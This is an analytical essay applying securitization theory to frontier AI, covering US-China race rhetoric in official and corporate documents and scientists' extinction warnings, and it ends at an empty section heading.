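# Securitization theory applied to frontier AI development

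## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is a framework in international relations that explains how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and how a government or another actor thereby wins acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the Copenhagen School, developed it in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Researchers have applied it mostly to migration, religion, climate change and disease. Some now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments and scientists often discuss those models in terms of national survival or human extinction.

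Securitization is the process in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and their acceptance justifies extraordinary measures. These are actions outside the normal rules and procedures of politics, such as secrecy or emergency orders. Critics have steadily faulted the theory for offering no test of whether the threat is real.

### Origins

Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* traces the idea to a working paper that Wæver wrote in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. Security scholars were then arguing over whether their field should cover only armies and the use of force or also poverty, pollution and migration.

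In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver identified two unexamined assumptions in the debate over widening the concept of security: that security exists as a fact before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. If security is widened on these assumptions to mean survival, development, freedom and identity for everyone, it covers everything anybody wants from politics, and the word no longer distinguishes one political goal from another. Yet the word still brings to mind states, enemies and defence, so an activist who calls pollution a security problem to get attention for it may also prompt a centralised state response and a search for foreigners to blame.

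Wæver proposed studying what officials do with the word "security". His main case was communist Eastern Europe, where ruling parties linked "order" to the survival of the system and could treat almost any contact with the West as a danger to it. Anyone who wanted change there had to avoid provoking that response. West German politicians of the détente period therefore tried first to reassure the Eastern regimes, to remove the threat they used to justify domestic restrictions, and hoped those restrictions would then loosen. Wæver's motto for this was "less security, more politics".

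Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published a fuller statement of the theory in 1998, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The book combined Buzan's earlier idea that insecurity arises in five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental) with Wæver's earlier account of how an issue in any of them becomes a security issue. It supplied most of the theory's standard definitions. It was read mainly in Europe. By Baele and Thomson's count, the European journal *Security Dialogue* has published more than seventy articles on securitization since 1995, while the American journal *International Security* has published none.

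### Saying "security" as an act

Wæver borrowed the central idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some sentences change the world rather than describe it. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Austin called such utterances performative, and later writers use the term speech acts. Austin distinguished the words themselves (the locution) from what the speaker does in saying them, such as promising or warning (the illocution), and from their effects on listeners (the perlocution).

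Suppose a minister tells parliament that foreign ownership of the ports threatens the nation's survival. The locution is the sentence itself, the perlocution is its effect on listeners, who may be alarmed or indifferent, and the illocution is what the minister does by saying it. Wæver cares most about the illocution. By speaking of security, the minister moves the ports from an area where people bargain over costs to one where the state claims a "special right" to use whatever means will stop the threat. The minister has made this claim to power whether or not the sentence is true.

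Making a security claim is risky for the speaker. Wæver compares it to raising a bet: the speaker turns a concrete matter into a test of principle, and if the call fails, the speaker loses more than the matter at hand. The Eastern European regimes faced this risk in 1989. They had survived earlier crises by sacrificing the old leader and installing a new one, who called for order, and the rest of the elite accepted the call. In the final crisis, nobody wanted to take the leader's place and make the call. Wæver had written earlier that year that the most interesting thing about such an act is that it might fail, and admits to having missed what this implied.

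### Actor, referent object, threat, audience, measure

The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the attempt. The 1998 book allows for political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, though most actors who have any success hold a position that gives their words authority. The actor names a referent object, which is the thing that needs protection. This is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online guide that quotes the book's definitions, lists others, such as a form of government, an industry, a religious community, the climate and even a single local species. The referent object must have a recognised claim to survive. The actor presents something as a threat to it.

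The theory also involves an audience and a measure that the threat supposedly justifies. The audience is those whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a legislature, the public or an official elite. A securitizing move is an attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. It succeeds, and securitization takes place, only if the relevant audience accepts it.

Baele and Thomson treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war". The actor was a head of state, the threat was a virus, the referent objects were the nation and its citizens, and the audience was the French public. Governments followed such speeches with measures that included curfews and lockdowns. Donald Trump used an executive order to have two cabinet secretaries coordinate the production of medical supplies. Sweden's government, by contrast, mostly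 avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

The 1998 book also places every issue on a scale. A non-political issue is left alone by the state, and few people argue about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it and spend money on it under the normal rules, and opponents can fight them over it. When an issue is securitized, those rules no longer bind the people who handle it. Issues can move in either direction. Desecuritization returns an issue from the politics of survival to ordinary political argument and rules. The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization because securitization leaves less room for disagreement, though Wæver's essay ends by allowing that securitizing may at times seem necessary.

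A securitizing move is more likely to succeed under what Buzan and his co-authors call facilitating conditions, though none of them guarantees success. The speaker needs standing with the audience. The speaker also has to present the issue as a matter of survival, because complaining that something is costly or unfair is a request only for ordinary politics. History can help too. A warning about tanks at the border is more persuasive because the audience already knows what tanks at a border have meant in the past.

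### A power plant and a missile

The number of deaths an issue causes does little to determine whether it is treated as a security threat. In an invented example, smoke from a power plant just across the border in a neighbouring country kills ten people a year on this side. The neighbour's army then fires a missile across the same border and kills five. Over a decade, the plant will kill twenty times as many people as the missile did.

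Almost any government would still treat the missile as the security problem. Wæver's essay gives a reason. In the tradition that states have built up, security is about contests of will, in which one side tries to force something on the other, and the other's ability to resist shows whether it is still sovereign. A missile is part of such a contest. Environmental harm is generally unintentional, which in Wæver's view places it outside "the realm of will" without making it less serious.

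The president (the actor) says on television that the neighbour (the threat) has attacked the nation (the referent object), and asks parliament (the audience) to approve mobilisation and press censorship (the measures). Parliament approves them that night. Meanwhile, the environment ministry handles the smoke by commissioning a study and opening talks about filters.

But under the theory, either case could go the other way. If the president said that the neighbour was poisoning the nation on purpose, and parliament agreed and authorised a raid on the plant, the smoke would become a security issue, even though it still caused ten deaths a year. The missile might not become one if the neighbour apologised for a misfire and paid the families, and the government chose to believe the apology. Weak governments have particular reason to believe it. Wæver notes that small states often avoid labelling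 an inconvenience a security problem when they can do nothing about it, and gives Finland's dealings with the Soviet Union as an example.

Leaders seem to sense that audiences want a threat to come from someone who means them harm. Benjamin Netanyahu and Donald Trump both called the coronavirus an "invisible enemy", as if it intended harm.

### Threats above the level of the state

Wæver's early writing left little room for a referent object larger than the state. He argued in 1995 that the security of states had a tradition and a set of practices behind it, while the security of the world or of humanity had neither. Buzan and Wæver returned to the question in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They had held that most securitization happens at a middle level, where states and similar groups find it easy to present each other as threats. A speaker has trouble finding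 an audience at the level of the whole world. They introduced macrosecuritization to describe securitization on a scale above the state, which can organise many national security concerns under one threat.

The Cold War is the obvious example, and *Greenland in Arctic Security*, by Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, traces its effects in one place. The establishment of the Thule Air Base in Greenland, part of the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, broke with full Danish sovereignty over the island. It also brought a forced relocation, which threatened the identity of the local Inughuit people and the households of their hunters. Depending on one's position, the referent object was, from the highest level to the lowest, the alliance, the state, the Inughuit people or a family's income.

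Other macrosecuritizations extend beyond alliances. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about Beijing's place in global security debates, covers security speech on behalf of humanity, civilization or nature, including speech against nuclear weapons. Humanity securitization is macrosecuritization in which the referent object is humanity as a whole, whereas in national securitization the referent object is the state and the threat is usually a rival state. The two can compete over a single technology. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) takes the idea of this conflict from the political scientist Nathan Sears and applies it to AI.

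Humanity is an awkward referent object because it has no parliament or officeholders. Anyone can speak on its behalf, but it is unclear who would have to agree. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reports that Buzan and Wæver themselves concede that the audiences of macrosecuritization are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify. In practice, a speaker who wants to protect humanity will mostly need the agreement of governments, each of which has its own state to protect.

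### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Plenty of security talk doesn't involve an enemy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats from risks by the kind of cause speakers point to. A threat, such as a missile, causes harm directly, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as poor maintenance at a reactor. A government responds to a threat by defending something against it, and to a risk by trying to govern the conditions, through precautions that may have no end date.

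Corry calls the second process riskification and argues that it is "not an instance of securitisation" but a distinct kind of politics with its own advantages and dangers. Others call both processes securitization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses twenty-five speech acts about AI from government agencies, scientific and technical organisations and the media, and finds two "grammars" in them. The threat-based grammar points to concrete adversaries and legitimises extraordinary measures, while the risk-based grammar favours prevention within traditional regulation. In this broader usage, risk-based securitization means treating an issue as a lasting risk to manage by precaution, without a named enemy or an emergency. Corry still has a point, because the word loses the precision that made it useful if every inspection regime counts as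 securitization in the full sense. The qualifier "risk-based" is therefore needed to keep the two processes distinct.

The smoking power plant could fall under any of the three logics:

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers point to | An enemy or other direct cause of harm | Conditions that make harm possible | A public problem on which interests differ |
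| What they want | To block the threat | To govern the conditions over the long term | A decision or a bargain |
| Usual means | Extraordinary measures | Precaution, monitoring, safety standards | Laws, budgets, negotiation |
| The power plant | "They are poisoning us": a raid on the plant | Permanent monitoring of the air and limits with a wide safety margin | Talks about filters and compensation |

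Dramatic language is a poor guide to whether an issue has been securitized. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe examined global discussions of climate change and found that speakers often used apocalyptic images, but exceptional measures rarely followed. Governments and international bodies mostly turned to risk management instead.

### Disputes within the theory

Specialists disagree about much of this, to the point that Guzzini, Balzacq and colleagues (2015) added "if any" to the question in the title of *What kind of theory*. These disagreements matter to anyone using the theory because they determine what counts as evidence.

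In the 1998 account, a securitizing move succeeds when the audience accepts it. Nobody has to adopt an extraordinary measure, but the argument must resonate enough to make such a measure possible to justify. Balzacq and his co-authors report the complaints that nobody has said how much resonance is enough or how a researcher would observe it. One scholar, in a study of trafficking in Central Asia, proposed a change in policy as the sign of success. A policy change is visible, but policies change by degrees, and a government may change one for reasons unrelated to the securitizing move.

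Wæver's writing is also inconsistent about the audience's role. The 1995 essay defines a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one, which gives the audience no role. Yet Stritzel (2007) cites a definition by Buzan and Wæver on which securitization is a successful speech act that builds a shared understanding, which requires more than one party. Stritzel concluded that the theory has two separate centres of gravity, the force of the words and the social process around them. That seems right, and in practice it would help to record acceptance and measures separately, since a legislature may agree that survival is at stake and then do nothing, or an agency may take drastic steps that nobody outside it has accepted.

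The audience is also hard to identify. Thierry Balzacq, whose work since 2005 has done much to revise the theory, gives listeners an active part. He argues that a securitizing move resembles a negotiation, whose result depends on the setting and each side's power. There may also be several audiences. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific ones, each with its own expectations of a speaker. Paul Roe's study of Britain in 2003 shows that a move can lead to action without every audience's support. Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support for invading Iraq, but Parliament formally agreed, and British troops went in. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act.

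In a one-party state, that audience may be a small circle of officials. Some critics doubt that the theory works there, since its contrast between normal and exceptional politics comes from liberal democracies. Claire Wilkinson, writing on Kyrgyzstan, objected to the presumption that European ideas of state and society hold everywhere. Juha Vuori, writing on China, argued that researchers can use the theory in such places if they adapt their ideas of audience and extraordinary politics.

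The scholars of the Paris School doubt that speeches matter so much. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault, and they study officials' daily work. Didier Bigo studies "insecurity professionals" such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. As they work together, they come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as a single problem, and no minister has to announce that migrants threaten the nation's survival for this to happen. Balzacq describes something similar in the European Union's databases. As officials made the systems work together, the security field grew, and some staff who had previously done other jobs began to turn into security professionals. Tugba Basaran adds that states have used ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, even though these zones look like an exceptional measure.

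If the Paris School is right, extraordinary measures are an unreliable sign of securitization, because much of it happens through routine practice. The evidence is persuasive for places like the European border, where large security bureaucracies already exist. The theory is less good at explaining how securitization begins. Someone had to fund the databases, for example, and presumably had to justify the spending. Many researchers now study speech and practice together.

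Newcomers tend to object that the theory neglects whether the danger is real. Mainstream security scholars have suggested that the Copenhagen School takes threats to national security too lightly. Other critics say the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it.

Wæver replies that the label never follows from the danger alone. Calling something a security problem is "also a political choice", because even a grave danger can be met with emergency powers or by other means, such as taxes. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Most societies accept the accidents as a given, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Vuori also defends Wæver's focus on the illocution because it keeps people responsible for using the language of security.

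This is a good reply to the charge that the theory denies real dangers. One can believe that a danger is real, even that it could kill everyone, and still ask what happens when people treat it as a matter of security. But the theory does not help someone decide whether to believe a particular alarm, which requires evidence about the danger itself. Judging that securitization would be just requires the same evidence. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* says that such a judgement cannot depend simply on what actors believe.

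### Five questions for a case

Securitization researchers have mostly studied securitizing moves that succeeded, and Baele and Thomson complain that these researchers rarely explain how they chose which speeches to study. Asking the same questions of every case, including the failures, partly guards against both habits.

1. Who spoke? A president, a company and a group of scientists can use the same sentence and claim quite different powers with it.
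2. What did the speaker want to protect? The state and humanity are the usual candidates, and a speaker may slide from one to the other.
3. From what? A named rival points towards threat-based securitization, and a set of dangerous conditions towards the risk-based kind.
4. Before which audience? The one that matters most is the one that could say no.
5. With what measure? This means what the speaker asked for, what anyone then did, and whether the normal rules would have allowed it anyway.

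## Race language in American government and company documents

American officials and technology executives often describe AI development as a race against China. In securitization theory this is usually a move towards national securitization, because the speaker wants to protect the United States or its technological lead from a rival state that might get ahead. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early study of this language, written in November 2017, the year China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. It describes three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it can discourage cooperation and provoke the race it describes. An actual race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict. The winner of a race may also hold a dangerous amount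 of power.

Official documents and company statements are good evidence of the danger from race rhetoric but poor evidence of the danger from an actual race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. American officials and companies could therefore change policy by talking about a race even if they are wrong about it.

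### Counting words in twenty-five texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure this language in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the study that found a threat-based and a risk-based "grammar" in American speech about AI. The news articles among its twenty-five texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers used text-analysis software to tag passages with thirty codes, labels such as "threat", "adversary" or "regulation". They drew the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

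"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 codings, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" far more often (66 times) than with "threat" (7) or "adversary" (1). "Adversary" coincided more often with "militarization" (18 times) than with "regulation".

The sharpest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Congress created the commission as a temporary body to advise it and the president. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The researchers also counted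 696 references to China in the commission's report. They classed the report as threat-based and the order as mainly risk-based.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for why some texts focus on threats and others on risks. The first is that a national security commission has a mandate to look for threats, while a White House running domestic policy has rules to write. The second is political, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the second explanation inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, mostly discussed risks.

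There is also some doubt about which report the study counted. The study dates it to 2019, and its bibliography lists the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019). That document has 96 pages, so 696 references would average more than seven a page, yet its contents list, opening letter, preface and first few pages of argument name China only six times in total. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) has 756 pages, so the same count would average slightly less than one a page. The count therefore probably comes from the final report, which the study misdated.

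The mistake, if it is one, affects the argument in two ways. First, a total of 696 is less striking in a very long report, where it suggests a recurring subject rather than an obsession. Second, the commission delivered its final report in March 2021, when Biden was already president, so the study's main example of threat language no longer belongs clearly to the Trump years.

### What the counts miss

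Each code in the study marks a subject, which a writer can discuss without raising an alarm about it. The study's highest "militarization" figure for any single text, 43.7%, is for a 2020 briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background papers for members of Congress. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells interpret the figure as a sign of a stronger focus on immediate threats. A simpler explanation is that a briefing on military AI has to mention the military often.

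Counting words can also miss an important sentence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most capable people at most cognitive tasks. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. A word count would rank AGI as a minor topic, although the report's most drastic proposal was to build it.

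The choice of texts also made security language likely, because the researchers looked for government documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Their main contrast uses an order about domestic safety to represent Biden, although his administration had cut China off from advanced chips a year before he signed it.

Above all, frequencies don't show who the audience was or what measures were proposed. For example, in the commission's interim report, the commissioners wrote that "the future of our national security and economy are at stake" and called for the national will that Americans had summoned at earlier critical moments. This is close to the language of survival, but their five lines of effort were research funding, military uses of AI, recruitment, protection of technological advantages and cooperation with other countries.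 They also wanted any protective measures to preserve free inquiry and free enterprise. Congress could do nearly all of this through ordinary budgets and laws. Congress had also asked for the report, so the commissioners were addressing an audience that had already decided AI was a security matter.

### From winning the competition to removing the rules

The final report was blunter. It opened with a warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and as The Washington Times (2021) reported, the commission told Congress that the country "must win the AI competition" with China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and several other members came from business. The commission's requests included five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

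The clearest case of a measure following the language came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The audience that accepted the argument is harder to identify, because it overlapped with the speakers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing reporting by *Wired*, traces the key work on the controls to a few people who had moved between a Washington research centre and the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had been a member of Schmidt's commission. Such officials did not need to persuade the public or Congress, because the executive branch already controlled export licensing.

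Trump's second administration kept the race language but used it instead to argue against regulation. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both passages as examples of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

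The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the AI Race* and wrote in the first line that the United States is racing "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate, and faster government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, objects that this framing treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

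In the Copenhagen School's usual examples, a government invokes survival to gain the power to censor, detain or mobilise. Here a government invokes a rival to free private companies from rules, including rules that state governments might write. This can still fit the theory, which defines extraordinary measures by their break with normal procedure, because suspending oversight could be such a break. But deregulation is also a routine policy that many Republicans favour for other reasons. An administration that repeals a rule it already disliked is probably not securitizing AI just because it mentions China.

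The proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years is a better test, because it would have suspended an ordinary power of fifty legislatures. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Abiri recounts that the House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but it never became law. The supporters had argued that survival was at stake to an audience that could refuse them, and they did not get the measure they asked for.

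By 2026 some officials had stopped arguing that there was a race and assumed one. In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Pentagon took an "AI arms race" for granted. *Two Loops* (2026), a March research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, opens by describing the two countries as already "locked in a contest" that would shape the balance of power for decades. Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When the race is assumed, it is harder to dispute, because a reader first has to change the subject, and researchers have less to observe. If officials write the race into budgets and purchasing plans without arguing for it, studying their daily work, as the Paris School does, will reveal more than looking for more dramatic speeches.

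People in other countries also read these documents. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), whose contributors include a former Japanese foreign minister and the war historian Lawrence Freedman, makes a similar case. According to Computer Weekly's report on the essays, their central warning is that the race framing can become self-fulfilling.

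### Companies as securitizing actors

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Company leaders had made similar appeals for years. In 2017, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

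When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for policies that would let democratic AI prevail over authoritarian AI. Google used milder language, describing a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. OpenAI treated democracy, as well as the state, as the referent object. Yet one of the measures it requested in democracy's defence was looser copyright limits on training data, which are the subject of a commercial dispute between AI developers and publishers.

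The speakers agree about the rival and disagree about almost everything they want done:

| Speaker | Measure wanted for the sake of the race | What the speaker sells |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and Palantir | More Pentagon spending on AI | Data and software to the military, among others |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | AI models |
| Nvidia | No tightening of chip controls, which it called "misguided" | Chips |
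| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits | AI models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests | Investments in technology companies |

Nvidia and Amodei make incompatible claims about chips. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, agreed that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China building its own. Amodei sees the same chips as a way for a rival to catch up. A legislator could fully accept that China is a threat and still not know how to vote. In Wæver's theory, claiming a threat makes exceptional measures possible but does little to determine which ones, and here the speakers' business interests seem to have decided which they favored.

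Transformer allows that some of these people, despite their self-interest, are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also discloses its own connections. Its main funder supported two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's approach to China, and the article draws on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 warning. The same few names recur throughout this criticism. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its evidence about China, shares two of the *Triple Risk* paper's three authors. The quotations from companies are easy to check, but papers that repeat one another's view of China should not count as independent findings.

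### Does race talk lower safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that companies and AI safety organisations use an alleged arms race to justify levels of risk that no public body has approved. Both are researchers at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the industry. They compare this with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, later helped to found the formal analysis of technological risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of about one death a year for every ten thousand people exposed, which he thought was roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

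Starr distinguished calculating a risk from deciding to accept it. In a democracy, he argued, technologists should calculate the risk and society should decide how much to tolerate in return for the benefits. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now do both. They also accuse developers of making established terms meaningless. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An engineer can hardly write one for a general-purpose model with no specified use. The researchers argue that if the Pentagon adopts such models under weaker standards, adversaries will be able to exploit them more easily, and the race will damage the security its supporters want to protect.

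American regulators developed nuclear safety standards during the Cold War, when the world had far more nuclear weapons than it does now, so rivalry with a hostile power can leave time for safety standards. The comparison is weaker evidence that race language has loosened AI safety standards. Developers had commercial reasons to prefer loose standards long before they talked about China, and measuring the safety of a general-purpose model is hard in any political climate. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize talk of existential risk, which they say has the same effect, so race language is only part of their objection.

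Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly, deny rivals the key chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards democracy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument that year. If advanced AI gives its first owner lasting superiority, and an authoritarian government would use it to dominate others, then arriving second could be a loss that no later policy can repair. On those premises, it may be worth giving up some caution to arrive first.

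Much then depends on what the rival would do if the United States slowed down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* considers the objection that a country adds little danger by joining a race its opponent has already begun. They decline to say what the country should do if its opponent were certain to race, but they reply that no such certainty exists and that restraint makes the opponent substantially less likely to race. This reply is fairly persuasive, although a government that doubts it can observe the other side's laboratories will find it hard to act on. Abiri disputes a different premise, that a lead would last, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. A lead that short is a weak reason to abandon safeguards. It may also make both sides more anxious, since a country two per cent ahead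 can imagine being behind by next year.

### Who has been persuaded?

Senators have taken up some of this language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses connected American values with lightly regulated AI development. Altman made the connection partly by appealing to the needs of small businesses. A number of senators then repeated the witnesses' argument. This is about as close as a transcript comes to showing that an audience accepted a securitizing move, though some of the senators had surely worried about China before any executive mentioned it.

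Sacks, the New America specialist, describes an "open secret" in Washington that a proposal with the word China attached will get done. The failed ban on state laws is an exception. It would be more accurate to say that lawmakers readily accept China as a reason to spend money and restrict exports, but have been less willing to accept it as a reason to give up the power to regulate.

Companies have also addressed the public directly. The campaign that Andreessen Horowitz paid for in 2024 urged Californians to tell their legislators that the safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. This spending shows that companies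 want public support, but it is not evidence that they have it. Voters can want the United States to stay ahead of China and also want safety tests, so they would have accepted the argument in the relevant sense only if they were willing to give up the tests to keep the lead.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) uses construal-level theory to explain why people might react differently to different kinds of AI. According to this psychological theory, people think about distant things abstractly and familiar things concretely. Someone who works with a commercial AI model every day knows its strengths and weaknesses, and can compare an official's warning with that experience. Almost nobody has direct experience of a rival state's secret AGI programme, so an official can describe it as a threat to civilisation and meet little resistance. By classifying more research, a government can create the distance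 that makes its warnings persuasive.

No survey data support this theory, and part of the American record fits it badly. The 2019 commissioners set AGI aside and based their case on the narrower AI systems of the day. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", but the administration kept talking about a race, so race language evidently does not depend on AGI. Max could reply that China was the abstract and distant thing in those cases. That would defend the psychological explanation, but not the claim that the type of AI makes the difference. A survey could separate the two by describing the same Chinese lead to every respondent, once in chatbots and once in a secret AGI project, and asking which safety rules they would give up to close it.

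## Scientists' extinction warnings and the protection of humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was an attempt at humanity securitization because the signers wanted to protect everyone from a technology, whereas people who describe AI development as a race usually want to protect the United States from China.

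Some people have made both appeals. Sam Altman signed the statement, and less than two years later OpenAI warned the White House about the Chinese Communist Party. Someone can hold both views without contradiction by believing that AI is deadly if handled carelessly and that China would handle it carelessly. But a government that speeds up AI development to beat China will find it hard to ask China for restraint.

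The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced longer statements in Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. In Beijing the participants warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They added that technical research, combined with "a prudent international governance regime", could reduce most of the risks and make many benefits possible.

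### Threat language and risk language

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which coded twenty-five texts, classes the 2023 statement as threat-based macrosecuritization. The signers named extinction as the harm and humanity as the victim, and they compared AI with nuclear war, a danger for which governments have long accepted exceptional measures. The study classes the scientists' dialogues as risk-based. In Beijing, the participants pointed to conditions that make harm possible, such as unsafe development and use, and wanted research and international rules to improve them.

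The risk-based label suits the dialogues well. The threat-based label is a looser fit for the 2023 statement, whose signers wrote of "mitigating" a "risk", named no enemy and requested no particular measure. The statement's comparison with pandemics suggests vaccine stocks and disease monitoring, while its comparison with nuclear war could suggest treaties or a bigger arsenal. It reads as a threat mostly because of the word "extinction", which leaves no room for compromise. The statement is half a securitizing move, because the signers claimed that survival was at stake but proposed no extraordinary measure. Executives could sign it without agreeing to do anything, which may help explain why so many did.

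The study's counts give some support to the idea that fear of a catastrophe leads writers to ask for rules, while fear of an adversary leads them to think about military power. Across all twenty-five texts, the code "catastrophic" coincided with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" coincided with "militarization" far more often than with "regulation". These counts are small, and they don't measure who was persuaded.

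Not every expert endorsed the extinction warnings. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* rejected the idea of an existential threat and called for regulations that would address "the real risks of these applications and not fictional ones". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that even such critics present humanity as being in danger. Their reading is too broad, because someone who wants regulators to deal with present harms and ignore talk of extinction is resisting the securitizing move and asking for ordinary politics.

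The British government had begun to accept the language of existential risk before the statement appeared. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, cite a news report from 25 May 2023 that the government had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time. The statement came out five days later, so it can't have caused this change. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been meeting the leaders of AI companies, and the relevant audience in London seems to have heard the warning in private.

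### Why warnings on behalf of humanity tend to fail

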